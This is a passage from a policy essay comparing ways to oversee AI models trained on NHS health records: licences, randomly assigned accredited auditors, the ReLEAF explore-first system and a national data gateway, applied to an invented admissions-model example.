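A licence would also be politically contentious. In the call for evidence, 77% of patients and members of the public told the MHRA that the current framework was too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents called it restrictive. Introducing a licence would firmly favour the view of patients and the public. It would also require a regulator that understands both data and medicine. The ICO would bring expertise in data, and the MHRA would bring expertise in medicine.

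### Accredited auditors

A specialist firm that audits fifty models a year will learn things that a custodian with three AI projects won't. The firm could count admissions by district before training and run simulated attacks on the model afterwards.

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues compare audits in fields such as finance and the environment to work out how outsiders might audit algorithms. They conclude that audits alone are unlikely to hold developers to account. A lot depends on who chooses the auditors, what they can see and who oversees them.

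Audits have an obvious weakness if developers choose and pay their auditors, because an auditor who fails too many clients will lose business. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factory pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own auditors. Those auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher.

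The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and re-measured some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the pollution limit. The factories then cut their pollution.

Medical devices are a closer and more discouraging precedent. The French company PIP paid a German firm, TÜV Rheinland, to assess its system for making breast implants. The firm certified the system while PIP was secretly using industrial silicone, and French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. Payment may not be why the assessors missed it, since PIP set out to deceive them. Either way, the certificate protected patients less than they would have assumed.

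The NHS could copy the Gujarat scheme. A custodian would pick each auditor at random from an accredited list, pay them from a levy on all applicants, and have a second auditor repeat one audit in ten. This should work well for testing models, because two auditors who run the same attack on the same model ought to get similar results.

It would work less well for judging a project's purpose. Two careful auditors may disagree about whether past admissions are a fair measure of need, so a repeat audit can't easily distinguish a lenient auditor from a thoughtful one. The auditor also can't stop a project. The custodian has that power, and would have to withhold the data or the model unless the audit report was satisfactory.

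### Less review first, more control later

All these designs ask researchers to explain their purpose before they see any data. Ito and colleagues point out that this can be hard when the data were not collected for research. The researchers in Cheshire and Merseyside, for instance, needed the records to find out that their medication-review code was nearly useless.

ReLEAF, the system that Ito and colleagues propose, lets researchers explore first. It works like this:

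1. The custodian calculates summary statistics from the real records and adds noise under differential privacy.
2. Language models write programs that generate artificial records to match those statistics.
3. Researchers download the artificial records and explore them, without a detailed review of their purpose.
4. To check a finding, they describe their project and its public interest, then submit a specific question and the code to answer it.
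5. An expert reviews the request, runs the code on the real records and releases the output if it gives away nothing about an individual.

The team tried it with 4 graduate students, then 6 researchers, then 90 undergraduates, all using data about Japanese schoolchildren. The expert rejected 11 of the researchers' 40 requests and 13 of the undergraduates' 203. Most reviews took less than half an hour in the researchers' trial and less than ten minutes in the undergraduates'. That speed is appealing compared with a wait of 8 to 15 months.

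The comparison is also between quite different things. These were small studies of educational data with one expert reviewer, who was also an author of the paper. In the last trial, the reviewer saved time by not reading the code closely when the output made sense without it. An AI assistant that helped users prepare their requests approved a table showing one pupil alone in the least active group, and the human reviewer had to catch it.

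The artificial records can also mislead researchers. In earlier work by the same team, only 36% of researchers' analyses of artificial data held up on the real data. Artificial patient records might not have revealed the useless medication code unless the custodian had thought to include the relevant statistic.

ReLEAF's technical limits would block some models without a committee's involvement. The prototype limits each request to ten minutes on two processors and a 10-megabyte output file. A simple admissions model might fit, but Foresight's parameters alone would fill almost 100 such files at four bytes each. A custodian could raise the limits only for projects that had passed a fuller review. It would also need new rules for releasing models, since Ito and colleagues designed the system for ordinary statistical results.

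People may trust technical limits on researchers' access to health data. In 2021, three citizens' juries compared three ways of using health data in the pandemic and judged OpenSAFELY the most transparent, trustworthy and secure. Researchers develop their code on dummy data, and the platform runs it on the real records. However, OpenSAFELY also reviews projects, so the juries weren't endorsing technical limits alone.

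The serious objection is that nobody might ask whether the project is a good idea. ReLEAF's reviewer checks that an analysis matches its project description, a test that is easy to pass if the description is poor. Some researchers left their descriptions filled with placeholders such as "test", and the reviewer rejected those requests.

But the reviewer also receives the code, which an ethics committee normally doesn't, and the code includes the line that defines the prediction target. If the custodian told the reviewer to compare that line with the stated purpose, and allowed enough time for it, light review could include a fairly good purpose audit. The audit would also come after the team had explored the data and knew what it wanted to predict.

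### One admissions model under five designs

Suppose the admissions team works in the invented region from the worked purpose audit. It wants to train a model on past emergency admissions, then take it out of the secure environment for GPs to use. The project is lawful and secure, but the model will score sick patients in the southern district too low.

| Design | Who could stop it | At what stage | On what grounds | What might still get through |
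|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee with AI expertise | The committee, with an unfavourable opinion | Before the team gets any records | The target treats southern patients unfairly | The flaw, if nobody supplies counts by district |
| Single national gateway | The gateway | Before access, or later by ending the agreement | The target doesn't fit the purpose, or the team wants more data than it needs | The flaw, if the gateway is eager to show quick approvals |
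| Licence to train | The regulator | Before training, or later by withdrawing the licence | The team hasn't justified a high-risk use | A model that the team describes as pure research |
| Accredited auditors | The custodian, relying on the auditor's report | Before training, and again before the model leaves | The target fails the audit, or the model reveals patients' details | The flaw, if the auditor is lenient |
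| Light review with checked outputs | The output reviewer | When the team submits its code or asks to take the model out | The output reveals someone's details or doesn't match the project | An accurate, private model that sends help to the wrong district |

Light review, as Ito and colleagues tested it, would probably let the model through, because the model does what the team said it would do. Under the other designs, someone has grounds to object to the target but may lack the evidence, which is a comparison of admissions, deaths and GPs' judgements in two districts. The gateway's analysts could produce this comparison, but a committee, regulator or auditor would first need the custodian's help.

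### Dividing the work

Running every project through all five would work badly, even if it looked safe. Respondents to the call for evidence have already complained to the MHRA about duplicated and fragmented oversight. If four custodians in turn take three months each, the team waits a year, and all four may have spent that time on security details such as passwords.

A second review is worth having when it is likely to catch something the first missed. Suppose two reviewers each notice 60% of bad prediction targets. Together they will notice 84% if they work independently, but barely more than 60% if both read the same form and think mainly about privacy.

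That favours giving each job to one body and holding it accountable for the result. The custodian or gateway is the natural body to decide whether a purpose is acceptable, since it holds the records and can refuse access. An ethics committee with AI expertise could advise it publicly, adding some of the independence and legitimacy that a custodian lacks. The research team would commit to a prediction target after exploring artificial records or seeing the custodian's counts, but before training any model on real records.

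The secure environment's staff could keep testing models from ordinary projects. Auditors drawn by lot could test general-purpose models like Foresight and any model the custodian built or paid for. A hospital that trains a model on its own records would still avoid this process unless the law required it, which is the best remaining argument for a licence.

Dividing the work risks repeating the problem with Foresight, where each organisation could assume that another had checked. The body that approves the purpose could reduce this risk by writing down the exact prediction target, the groups to test and the uses it has ruled out. Whoever tests the finished model would have to start from that document.
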